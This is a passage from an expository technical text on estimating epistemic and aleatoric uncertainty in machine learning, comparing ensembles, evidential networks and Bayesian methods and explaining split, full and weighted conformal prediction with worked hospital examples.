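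The team compared eight methods with a *reference distribution*, which they built by training ten networks from different random starts on each of 20 freshly drawn datasets. The variance of this distribution includes data and procedural uncertainty but not bias.

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 cases | Epistemic variance, 500 cases | Error in noise estimate, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.076 |
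| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.122 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.131 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.163 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.152 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.967 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.122 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.187 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 1.936 |

With 100 cases, five methods estimated the epistemic variance at less than a quarter of the reference value. The averages for the other three do not show underestimation, although the paper describes it as universal, and the Laplace estimate is about a hundred times too high. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the curve. Their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds is sensible for ensembles and dropout, but unsafe for a badly fitted Bayesian network.

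Deep ensembles underestimate epistemic uncertainty partly because all the members share one training set. Hospital A's counting model is an extreme case because it has no random starting weights, so all ten copies in an ensemble would give 0.30 for the over-80s. Yet if the true rate is 30%, using a different sample of ten patients would typically change the estimate by 0.14. Bootstrap resampling recovers that 0.14 here, but it would fail if none of the ten patients had had the condition, because every resample would then give zero. On a real dataset of New York taxi trips, the deep ensemble also underestimated the reference variance for most trips, and the gap disappeared once Jiménez's team left out the part of that variance due to data uncertainty.

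### What ensemble disagreement tracks

Young argues that disagreement depends on the training procedure and need not follow epistemic uncertainty at all. The first demonstration uses the previous section's example, in which the rate among the over-80s is either 10% or 90% and the data come only from younger patients. The true epistemic term is 0.368 nats (the 0.531 bits in the table of two-member ensembles). In a faithful ensemble, half the members would predict 0.1 and half would predict 0.9.

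Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Early in training, their disagreement was 0.231 nats, which reflected only their random starting weights. By the end it had fallen to 0.00035, while the true value stayed at 0.368. Disagreement fell because training minimizes expected loss, and the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.5, so every well-trained member converges on it. As a result, the ensemble looks like the second row of that table when it should look like the first.

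This result applies to predictors trained across many datasets, each with its own hidden rate, so that hedging is the best policy. That covers models built to make predictions from a few examples supplied with the question. An ordinary ensemble, trained on one dataset, is closer to Young's second case, a linear model with more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes only the combinations of weights that affect predictions on the training data and leaves the others where they started. If each starting weight has standard deviation α, the variance of the members' predictions at x\* is

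α²‖Px\*‖²,

where Px\* is the part of x\* that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. If the true weights come from a normal prior with standard deviation τ, the correct posterior variance is τ²‖Px\*‖². The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the apparent uncertainty. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

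If a hospital model has one weight for younger patients and another for older ones, and the data include no older patients, each ensemble member's forecast for an 85-year-old would be the random weight it started with. Young mentions that a known fix is to draw the starting weights from the prior and anchor training to them. The ensemble then samples the posterior, provided the prior is defensible.

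A network's weights can remain uncertain without making its predictions uncertain. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses networks with one hidden layer and more units than they need. Swapping two units leaves the network's output unchanged, and so does splitting one unit's contribution between two. Uncertainty about the weights therefore persists even when unlimited data have fully determined the function. In simulations, the variance of the predictions vanished as the sample grew, while the variance of the weights stayed constant. Rügamer concludes that working with predictions instead of weights largely avoids the problem. It remains for methods that use the weights directly, such as some that update a network on new tasks while protecting the weights that mattered for old ones. In Young's problem, by contrast, the directions that the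 data leave undetermined do change the forecasts, in exactly the region where data are missing.

### Why evidential networks are hard to trust

An evidential network learns its second-order distribution from ordinary outcomes, and nobody ever observes a patient's true risk, let alone the right amount of uncertainty about it. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show what goes wrong. One common training loss draws a risk r from the network's distribution and averages the resulting error. With squared error and outcome y, the average is

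(m − y)² + Var(r),

where m is the mean of the distribution. Spread only adds to the loss, so the best distribution has none. After 3 cases in 10 patients, the network should output a rate of exactly 0.3 with complete certainty, just as it should after 300 in 1,000.

Another approach computes the loss from the mean alone. Beta(4, 8) and Beta(400, 800) both have mean one third, so they give the same loss on any data. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reports that the mean-based loss is widespread in regression, while classification more often uses the averaged loss.

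Developers prevent the collapse by adding a penalty of strength λ on distributions that are too narrow, but the penalty then largely determines the uncertainty estimate. Bengs and colleagues simulated tosses of a fair coin and measured the width of the fitted distribution on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (uniform). With ten tosses, the width was 0 for λ = 0.00001, 7.4 for λ = 0.1 and 9.96 for λ = 10. One thousand tosses with λ = 0.1 gave the same width, 4.87, as a hundred thousand tosses with λ = 10, so someone reading the output could not tell which dataset had produced it.

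Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended the criticism to regression and counts. They describe the penalty as setting an uncertainty budget for the whole training set, with no reason for that budget to match the true uncertainty. In their main simulation, all training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and they compared the networks with a reference distribution from 100 resampled training sets. The evidential intervals were far from the reference intervals, especially for inputs between 0.5 and 1, and changing λ over several orders of magnitude didn't help much. Later results from Jiménez's team agree. Evidential regression got the average epistemic variance right with 500 cases, but its noise estimates were among the worst in the comparison.

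### Ranking cases without trusting the scale

Defenders of these estimators can reply that many uses need only a ranking. A hospital choosing which patients a doctor should review first, or which records to label next, only has to know which forecasts are more uncertain. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why evidential networks perform well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Young's formula for linear models also supports this reply. If the prior treats all directions alike, the ensemble's variance is the correct variance multiplied by a constant, so it ranks patients correctly even when the scale is badly wrong.

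*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is the largest practical test of the reply. The researchers reimplemented 19 methods and ran 18 of them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Nearly all the methods could rank predictions by how likely they were to be wrong. The quality of the ranking barely changed when the researchers corrupted the photographs until accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, the ranking got worse as accuracy fell, which is discouraging for anyone with a small training set.

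But most of the methods did no better than a single ordinary network's confidence. A hospital that only wants to flag likely errors may gain little from paying for ten networks.

The separate epistemic number is harder to defend, because it rises and falls almost together with the aleatoric one. Some correlation is real, since ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45, well below what they measured. The correlation was only 0.15 when they used two unrelated methods, an ordinary network's entropy for aleatoric uncertainty and the *Mahalanobis distance* for epistemic uncertainty. This distance measures how far a case lies from the training classes in the network's internal representation. It was the best detector of corrupted photographs, but it had been tuned on corruptions of the same severity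 and was no longer the best on stronger ones.

Ranking also fails where bias or collapse is the main problem. In the synthetic regression, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was low where its curve was most wrong, so a reviewer who started with the most uncertain cases would have reached those errors last. Some decisions also depend on the size of the uncertainty, not just its rank. A rule such as "refer any patient whose risk has a standard deviation above 0.1" has no consistent meaning if the standard deviation depends on how the weights were initialised. Referring the most uncertain 5% of patients avoids this problem, but only labelled cases can show whether 5% is enough, and Hospital A has ten labelled cases from patients over 80.

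### Choosing an estimator

With up to a few thousand cases and a modest number of inputs, an exact or nearly exact Bayesian model is the best starting point. Hospital A's table of counts is one example, and a Gaussian process is the next step when age is recorded as a number instead of two groups. These models take little computing at this size, so the effort should go into the assumptions. The hospital can refit the model with several plausible priors or length scales and keep the whole range of answers as a credal set. If the forecast for an 85-year-old runs from 15% to 45% across those fits, the hospital should report that range instead of the forecast from a single posterior. The Gaussian process in the synthetic regression shows the danger of skipping this step, since it gave a low variance for a curve it had not learned.

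For images, text or tens of thousands of records, a deep ensemble of five to ten networks is a reasonable default if the budget allows that many training runs. When there is little data for the size of the network, each member should also be trained on its own resample of the data, so that the spread of predictions reflects at least some data uncertainty. Resampling may not help much, since the bootstrap ensemble in the taxi experiment was no closer to the reference than the plain one.

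If the budget allows only one training run, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation are the main candidates. Laplace can be added to a network someone else trained, and in the ImageNet benchmark it markedly improved the match between confidence and accuracy, using a separate validation set. Its hundredfold overestimate on 100 cases suggests that using it untuned on small samples is risky. Evidential networks make sense mainly when each prediction must be very fast and a ranking is enough. Full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is worth the computation mainly for small networks, or as a check on less computationally demanding methods.

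Bias cannot be estimated from the spread of predictions alone, however much compute is used. Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing it separately, with held-out cases or expert knowledge. For Hospital B's older patients, a few dozen labelled outcomes would reveal more about the model's error than making the ensemble ten times larger.

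## Building prediction sets with conformal prediction

A model's own estimate of its uncertainty can be too high or too low, so *conformal prediction* uses labelled cases to set the scale. It turns any model's outputs into prediction sets that contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%, on average over new cases. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the sets will be large. The only assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the data points carries no information, so a new case is statistically like the old ones. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable.

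To illustrate the method, suppose Hospital A has a second model, which predicts how many days a patient will stay.

### The split procedure

The most common version is *split* conformal prediction, which *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) traces to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. It has six steps.

1. Divide the labelled cases at random into a training set and a *calibration set* of n cases.
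2. Fit the model on the training set alone.
3. Choose a *nonconformity score* s(x, y), a number for how badly outcome y fits the model's prediction for input x. For length of stay, the usual score is the absolute error.
4. Compute the score of every calibration case and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
5. Choose a tolerated error rate α and compute the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold q is the kth smallest score, or infinity if k is larger than n.
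6. For a new input x, put every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ q into the prediction set.

Suppose Hospital A has 19 calibration patients, and the model's errors for them, in days, are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.4, 2.8, 3.1, 3.6, 4.4 and 6.2. For 90% coverage, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th error, 4.4 days. If the model predicts a stay of 8 days for a new patient, the prediction set runs from 3.6 to 12.4 days. For 95% coverage, k = 19 and the set runs from 1.8 to 14.2 days. For 96%, k rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the set contains every possible length of stay.

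The model was not trained on the calibration patients or the new patient, so it scores them all the same way, and their n + 1 scores are exchangeable. If no two scores tie, the new patient's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set contains the true outcome exactly when that rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage.

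The "+ 1" in the rank formula counts the new patient. Without it, someone with ten scores would take the ninth smallest and get coverage of 9/11, or about 82%, instead of the intended 90%.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) describes the same procedure as a test of each candidate outcome. An outcome's p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of the n calibration scores that are at least as large as the outcome's score. The prediction set contains every outcome whose p-value exceeds α. In the example, a stay of 12 days would give an error of 4.0. Two of the 19 calibration errors are at least that large, so the p-value is 3/20 = 0.15. This exceeds α = 0.10, so the 90% set includes 12 days.

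### Scores for classes and for quantities

A simple score for a classifier is one minus the probability it assigns to the outcome. If the threshold is 0.75, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25. For a patient with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for three diagnoses, the set contains the first two. For a patient with 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03, it contains only the first.

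Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that this score can cover easy cases too often and hard cases too rarely. An alternative, *adaptive prediction sets*, scores a diagnosis by the total probability of all diagnoses ranked above it, plus a random fraction of its own. The set then includes diagnoses from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches the threshold. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, these would be the smallest sets that reach the target coverage for every patient. Even when the probabilities are imperfect, the sets tend to spread coverage more evenly.

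Neither score helps much with Hospital A's original risk model. The model gives every patient under 80 a risk of 30%, so under the simple score "has the condition" scores 0.70 and "does not have it" scores 0.30. About 30% of the calibration patients have the condition, so the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.70. Every set therefore contains both outcomes, which makes the sets valid but useless. A set with one outcome can be right 90% of the time only for patients whose risk is at most 10% or at least 90%.

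For quantities, the absolute error gives every patient an interval of the same width. *Conformalised quantile regression*, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the width vary. The model predicts two quantiles of the outcome, l(x) and u(x), such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the score is

s(x, y) = max{l(x) − y, y − u(x)}.

This is the distance by which the outcome falls outside the predicted band, and it is negative when the outcome falls inside. The procedure then moves both ends of every band outwards by q. If the model predicts 2 to 5 days after routine surgery and 8 to 20 days after a hip fracture, and q is 1.5, the final intervals are 0.5 to 6.5 days and 6.5 to 21.5 days. If the original bands were too wide, q is negative and the intervals shrink.

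### Full conformal prediction

The split procedure holds back calibration cases that could have improved the model. *Full* conformal prediction uses all the labelled cases for both training and calibration. To test whether outcome c belongs in a new patient's set, the hospital adds the patient to the data with outcome c, retrains the model, and computes the scores of all n + 1 cases. Outcome c stays in the set if the new patient's score has rank k or lower. When c is the true outcome, training treats all n + 1 cases alike, so the proof above still works and gives the same guarantee.

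Full conformal prediction takes one training run per patient for each candidate outcome. With three possible diagnoses and a thousand patients, that is 3,000 runs. To predict length of stay, the hospital would have to try a grid of possible stays. Most applications therefore use the split version.

### How many calibration cases are enough

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. A hospital calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months, so it also needs to know how far off that threshold might be. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls the mean of the coverage but not its distribution across calibration sets. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the coverage of one calibrated predictor follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whatever the model or the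 data. For a 95% target, this gives the following figures.

| Calibration cases | Rank of the threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Coverage that 95% of calibrations exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 (no such score) | 0 (the set contains everything) | 1.00 |
| 19 | 19 | 0.048 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 96 | 0.021 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 951 | 0.007 | 0.94 |

The prediction set is finite only if k is no larger than n, which requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases: 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With the minimum of 19 cases for 95% coverage, the threshold is the largest calibration error, and there is a 14% chance that the true coverage is below 90%.

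Vovk shows how to guarantee coverage with a chosen level of confidence, rather than only on average. By his exact formula, being 95% confident that coverage is at least 95% requires at least 59 calibration cases, and with exactly 59 the threshold must be the largest score. By his simpler formula, with confidence 1 − δ, the error rate exceeds the target α by at most √(−ln δ/(2n)), where n is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.039, so a hospital that wants to be 95% confident of at least 90% coverage would aim for about 94%. Vovk describes the simpler formula as somewhat crude, and the exact one allows a smaller margin.

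Measuring coverage on a finite test set adds random variation to that already caused by the finite calibration set. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) separates these two sources. With 19 calibration patients and 50 test patients, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.056, so observed coverage of 90% would be weak evidence of a problem.

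Full conformal prediction also has this variation. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) measures its spread by an equivalent calibration size, which is the number of calibration cases at which split conformal prediction would vary equally.

### Coverage for each patient or group

The coverage guarantee also averages over patients, so high coverage for patients under 80 can hide prediction sets that never contain the true answer for patients over 80. Patients would reasonably want conditional coverage, which holds for people like them.

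Vovk, and separately Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage for every input without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input x, for every possible distribution. Then for any x that has zero probability of recurring exactly, such as a full set of precise laboratory values, its prediction interval for a quantity is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. For a classifier, the prediction set includes each label, however implausible, with at least that probability.

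The reason is that a sample can easily miss unusual behaviour in a small enough region. A group that makes up one in 100,000 patients has a 99% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. The sample would then look the same whatever the outcomes in that group. A method that must cover those outcomes regardless has to allow for any outcome around every x, since any x could lie in such a group.

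A weaker requirement is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of patients, ignoring smaller groups. The ordinary procedure meets this requirement if its overall error rate is at most αδ, because even if every error fell in one group of share δ, the error rate in that group would be at most α. For groups of at least 10%, this means running the procedure at 99.5% instead of 95%. Barber and colleagues proved that when the inputs vary continuously, no method that meets this requirement can produce substantially shorter intervals on average. The over-80s are 1% of Hospital A's patients, so guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group of at least that size would require 99.95% sets, which are very wide and need at least 1,999 calibration cases.

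Both results concern arbitrary groups. If the hospital instead names a few groups in advance, it can run the procedure separately in each, and the guarantee then holds within each group. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with an advertised error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, so both men and women could object to the advertised rate. The hospital can also separate cases by their true label, which controls how often the sets miss the condition in patients who have it. When groups overlap, Barber's team calculates a threshold at a slightly stricter level for each sufficiently large group that contains the patient, then uses the largest threshold.

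Calibrating each group separately uses up data quickly, because each group needs its own minimum number of cases. Hospital A's ten patients over 80 cannot support a finite 95% set of their own, since the threshold would have to be the 11th smallest of ten errors. They can support a 90% set, with the largest of the ten errors as its threshold. That set's coverage would average 91%, but there is an 11% chance that it would be below 80%. Using all ten patients for calibration would also leave none over 80 for training. If five went into the training set, the other five could support a level of at most 5/6, or 83%.

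Many methods fall between using one pooled threshold and using a separate threshold for each group. They don't guarantee exact coverage for each patient, but are designed to approach it as data accumulate. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) bounds the coverage error for a particular input by three terms: error in the learned score, error from a finite calibration set, and mismatch between the threshold used and the right one for that input. For an 85-year-old at Hospital A, a pooled threshold has little calibration error but possibly a large mismatch, because 99% of the scores come from younger patients. Giving most of the weight to calibration patients of a similar age reduces the mismatch, but the threshold then rests on about ten scores.

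### Repeated measurements of one unit

The way data is split can also break exchangeability. Hospital records often contain several admissions for one patient, and industrial records contain many readings from one machine. A random split of the rows puts some of a machine's readings in the training set and others in the calibration set. The model's errors are then measured on machines it was trained on.

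Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared two ways of choosing calibration data, using NASA's records of simulated turbofan engines. The task was to predict how many more cycles an engine would run before failure. They calibrated each method once on whole engines that were absent from training and once on randomly chosen rows, then tested it on new engines of the same kind, with a target of 95% coverage.

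| Split conformal prediction | Calibrated on whole engines | Calibrated on rows |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Coverage in the worst band of remaining life | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Average width, as a share of the outcome's range | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Row-level calibration produced twice the permitted error rate but made the intervals about a quarter narrower, so the faulty version would look better to anyone comparing widths. Coverage fell less with conformalised quantile regression, from 0.95 to 0.93, but coverage in its worst band also fell, from 0.85 to 0.81. The comparison involved no distribution shift. The loss came only from the split, because readings from an engine in the training data are easier to predict than readings from a new one.

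Lawal and colleagues conclude that anyone with repeated measurements should split calibration data by asset. For Hospital A, this means keeping all of a patient's admissions on the same side of the split. Two thousand readings from 20 engines provide much less information than two thousand independent cases, because errors on readings from the same engine tend to be correlated. If Hospital A wants a guarantee that applies to other hospitals, the relevant unit is the hospital, and its records cover only one.

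### Narrow sets where data are thin

The size of a conformal set depends on how wrong the model was on the calibration cases, so it reflects both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. But the procedure combines all those errors into one threshold. With the absolute-error score, Hospital A's 90% interval extends 4.4 days either side of the prediction for every patient, including an 85-year-old for whom the model had little relevant training data.

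Quantile regression does not reliably fix this. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, explain that predicted quantiles describe aleatoric uncertainty, not how well the model has learned those quantiles. In their illustration, standard conformal intervals stayed narrow across a region of inputs with almost no training data. The guarantee still holds because few test cases fall in such a region.

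Several methods widen the sets where the model has little data, but none extends the guarantee to patients who are not exchangeable with the calibration patients. Hospital B would at least have to reweight the calibration scores, as weighted conformal prediction does.

The remedy that Cabezas, Santos and colleagues propose is *EPICSCORE*, which adds a second model that predicts the first model's errors. The hospital splits the calibration set in two. On the first part, it fits a Bayesian model of the nonconformity score given the patient's description. This yields a predictive distribution F(s | x), which is wider where cases are few. The new score is

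s′(x, y) = F(s(x, y) | x),

the predicted probability of an error no larger than the one observed. The hospital then runs the ordinary split procedure with s′ on the second part of the calibration set.

Suppose the Bayesian model predicts an average error of 2 days for both a 60-year-old and an 85-year-old, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 3 days respectively. A 90% target would give a threshold of about 0.90 for s′ if the model were perfectly calibrated, but might give 0.95 if the model is overconfident. With a threshold of 0.95, and assuming normal distributions, the intervals would extend 4.5 days either side of the prediction for the 60-year-old and 6.9 days for the 85-year-old.

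Average coverage is guaranteed even if the Bayesian model is poor. Coverage for each patient approaches the target only as the calibration set grows, and only if F converges to the true distribution of the scores. With a finite calibration set, the Bayesian model determines how much extra width each patient's interval gets. If only a few calibration patients were over 80, the model's prior would largely determine the 6.9 days for that age group.

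In tests on 13 datasets, all the methods had average coverage close to the 90% target. On a score that penalises both width and misses, the version of EPICSCORE that uses a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout was best, or statistically level with the best, on 12 of the 13. This is good evidence that the extra model makes better use of the available width. But the test cases came from random splits of the same data, so the result is little evidence of how the method performs on inputs beyond the training range.

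### Envelopes of plausible models

In *CREDO*, Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026) note that EPICSCORE may need a large calibration set to learn the distribution of the scores. Their method instead includes epistemic uncertainty in the interval before calibration. They draw many plausible models from a Bayesian posterior, and each model gives a lower and an upper quantile for the patient. They discard a small share of the most extreme quantiles, then form an envelope from the lowest remaining lower quantile to the highest remaining upper quantile. They calibrate this envelope as they would a quantile band, by moving both ends by the same amount τ.

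The width of the final interval is the sum of the average width of the individual models' intervals (aleatoric), the extra width of the envelope (epistemic) and 2τ (calibration). Suppose the plausible models give an 85-year-old intervals that are 10 days wide on average, but the intervals lie in different places, so the envelope is 16 days wide. If τ is 1 day, the final interval is 18 days wide, of which 10 are aleatoric, 6 epistemic and 2 calibration. A doctor could see from this that more records of similar patients might narrow the interval considerably.

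A variant of CREDO also measures how far a patient is from the nearest training cases and discards fewer extremes when the distance is large. This guards against a posterior that is overconfident far from the training data.

The calibration step guarantees average coverage, as usual. The split between the three parts depends entirely on the posterior. The extra width for unusual patients also depends on the posterior, but calibration can remove some of it. If the envelopes are too wide for most patients, τ is negative and every envelope shrinks by the same amount, including those for older patients.

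To test whether the intervals widen in the right places, the team divided their average length for outliers by their average length for typical cases on 12 datasets. On measurements of concrete strength, the ratio was 1.15 for the distance-based variant and 0.83 for conformalised quantile regression, whose intervals were narrower for outliers. On house prices, the ratios were 1.64 and 1.36. On a dataset of superconductors, however, CREDO's ratio was slightly lower, at 1.09 against 1.14.

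### Prediction sets from credal sets

Javanmardi and colleagues start from a classifier that outputs a credal set, and ask for the smallest prediction set that would reach the target under every distribution in it. They allow each label k to enter the set at random with probability bₖ, and choose these probabilities to

minimise Σ bₖ, subject to Σ bₖ pₖ ≥ 1 − α for every distribution p in the credal set.

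The sum Σ bₖ is the expected size of the prediction set. If the credal set consists of all mixtures of a few distributions, such as an ensemble's predictions, it is enough to check the constraint for those few, and a standard linear-programming solver can solve the problem.

Hospital A's credal set for the over-80s, built from many priors, contained every risk from 0.25 to 0.42. For 90% coverage, the prediction set always includes "does not have the condition" and includes "has the condition" with probability 0.76. For the under-80s, whose risk lies between 0.299 and 0.301, that probability is 0.67. It is 0.09 higher for the older patients because the hospital knows less about them. Since a random draw decides whether "has the condition" is included, two identical patients can get different sets, which is awkward in a clinic.

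The coverage guarantee for these sets depends on the credal set. If the credal set always contains the true distribution, coverage reaches 90% for every patient. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which does not allow such an assumption about the data. If the credal set contains the true distribution for a share 1 − ε of inputs, coverage reaches 90% for at least that share. The prediction sets can be large, however. On CIFAR-10, credal sets that were valid for 90% of the images led to prediction sets with an average of 6.6 of the ten classes. Lowering the requirement to 80% reduced the average to 1.7.

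If nobody knows how often the credal set is valid, the hospital has to calibrate, and the natural data to use are cases whose true label probabilities are known. Researchers approximate these probabilities by asking many people to label the same image. With such data, the method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the prediction set for a new case has at least a 90% chance of containing that case's label. The experiments set the chosen probability to 90% as well.

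On a medical dataset that grades the quality of MRI scans, only 33% of cases reached 90% coverage without calibration. Calibrating with label probabilities raised this share to 94%, but the prediction sets then contained an average of 1.93 of the two possible labels. Calibrating with ordinary single labels instead raised the share to 77%, and on CIFAR-10 it brought no improvement. Hospitals have only single labels for most outcomes, since nobody observes a patient's true risk.

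### What the gap between full and split sets measures

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, find that the difference between full and split conformal prediction can measure epistemic uncertainty. Two opposing effects make their prediction sets differ in size. The full version trains on the calibration cases too, which gives a better model and smaller sets. But it also trains on the new case with each candidate label in turn, which raises the model's probability for that label. They call the size of this increase the model's *formability* at that case. Where data is sparse, training on even a wrong label can raise its probability enough to include it in the set.

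For a Bayesian model, formability is tied exactly to the posterior variance. Let r be a possible probability of the label and w its posterior mean. Observing the label once multiplies the weight of each r by r, so the new mean is the average of r² divided by w. The rise is therefore

Φ = Var(r)/w, or equivalently Var(r) = wΦ.

Hospital A's posterior for the over-80s gives a mean risk of 4/12, or 0.333. One more older patient with the condition would raise it to 5/13, or 0.385. Multiplying that rise of 0.051 by the original mean gives 0.017, the posterior variance found earlier. For the under-80s, one more case would raise the mean risk by only 0.0007.

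This explains why full conformal prediction produced larger sets than split conformal prediction when data were scarce, in experiments on photographs and on a network of linked documents. The full method is usually said to suit small datasets because it wastes no labels, but its sets became smaller only as the training or calibration set grew, or when the researchers reduced the number of input features. Someone with little data should therefore compare the two methods before spending the extra computation on the full one.

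The difference in set size is a poor measure of uncertainty for an individual case, because recording only whether each label is in or out of the set discards most of the information. Zargarbashi and colleagues get better results by estimating wΦ directly. Averaged over image and graph benchmarks, their estimate identified wrong predictions about as well as the best existing methods. Estimating wΦ requires refitting the model for every candidate label, and the exact identity holds only for Bayesian training. The conformal guarantee covers the prediction sets but not this estimate. If the prior is badly chosen, even an accurate estimate of wΦ will be misleading, because the posterior variance it measures will be wrong.

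## Correcting prediction sets for a known or suspected shift

Hospital B's patients are not exchangeable with Hospital A's calibration patients, so sets that reach 95% coverage at Hospital A may fall well short at Hospital B. Several methods can correct for this, but each needs an assumption about what has changed. The easiest case is when only the mix of patients has changed.

### Weighting for a known change in the mix

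Under covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same at both hospitals, so Hospital A's errors on older patients are still informative about Hospital B's older patients. There are just too few of them in the calibration set. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by weighting each calibration case by the *likelihood ratio*

w(x) = (probability of x in the new population) / (probability of x in the old one).

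The method is called weighted conformal prediction. For a new patient with description x, the threshold is the smallest score t for which

(total weight of calibration cases with scores up to t) ≥ (1 − α)(Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x)).

The sum runs over the calibration cases. The new patient's weight w(x) appears only on the right, because that patient's score is unknown and the method treats it as infinite. If no finite t is large enough, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every outcome.

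The proof adapts the ranking argument behind ordinary conformal prediction. Suppose someone sees all n + 1 cases without knowing which is the new one. If the cases are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to w(xᵢ), so ranking the scores with these weights gives the right coverage.

Suppose Hospital A's calibration set for the length-of-stay model has the same make-up as its training data, with 1,000 patients under 80 and 10 over 80. Half of Hospital B's patients are over 80, so the weights are about 0.5 for each younger patient and 50.5 for each older one. The usual measure of how much information is left is the *effective sample size*,

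(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Here it is 1,010² / 25,758, so the 1,010 patients are worth about 40 equally weighted ones.

For a new patient over 80, the finite scores carry 95.2% of the total weight, so a 95% interval is only just finite. It can leave out finite scores carrying at most 0.24% of the total weight. Each older calibration patient carries 4.8%, so the interval must be wide enough to cover the largest of the ten older patients' errors. A 99% interval is infinite, which in effect means the system declines to predict and passes the case on.

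A new patient under 80 has a small weight, so even a 99.9% interval is finite. But this patient's 95% interval must also be wide enough to cover the largest of the ten older patients' errors. The guarantee still holds only on average over all of Hospital B's patients.

Calibrating each age group separately would avoid this. It would also need no weights, because a change in the groups' sizes doesn't affect the errors within them. But ten older patients are enough for only a 90% set. As a compromise, Min and colleagues combine the shift weights with extra weight for similar patients, although the guarantee for each patient holds only as the data grow without limit.

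### Estimating the weights

Hospital B can calculate these weights from one number, the share of its patients who are over 80. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which one hospital gives another only a summary of a sensitive characteristic. When a model also uses other inputs, Hospital B's calculation works only if those inputs have the same distribution within each age group at both hospitals.

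Otherwise the hospitals can train a classifier to tell their patients apart. They label Hospital A's descriptions 0 and Hospital B's 1, and the classifier estimates the probability p̂(x) that a description x came from Hospital B. The odds p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)) are proportional to the likelihood ratio, and the constant cancels out of the threshold formula. This method needs many descriptions from Hospital B, without their outcomes.

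Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with a simulated shift and a 90% target. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and using weights estimated by two kinds of classifier gave 91.0%. Coverage varied more between random splits than it did without a shift, because the effective sample size was smaller.

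Wrong weights can reduce coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) cites a result by Lei and Candès that the loss is at most half the average absolute error in the weights. If Hospital B reported that 40% of its patients were over 80 when the true share was 50%, coverage could fall by up to 10 percentage points.

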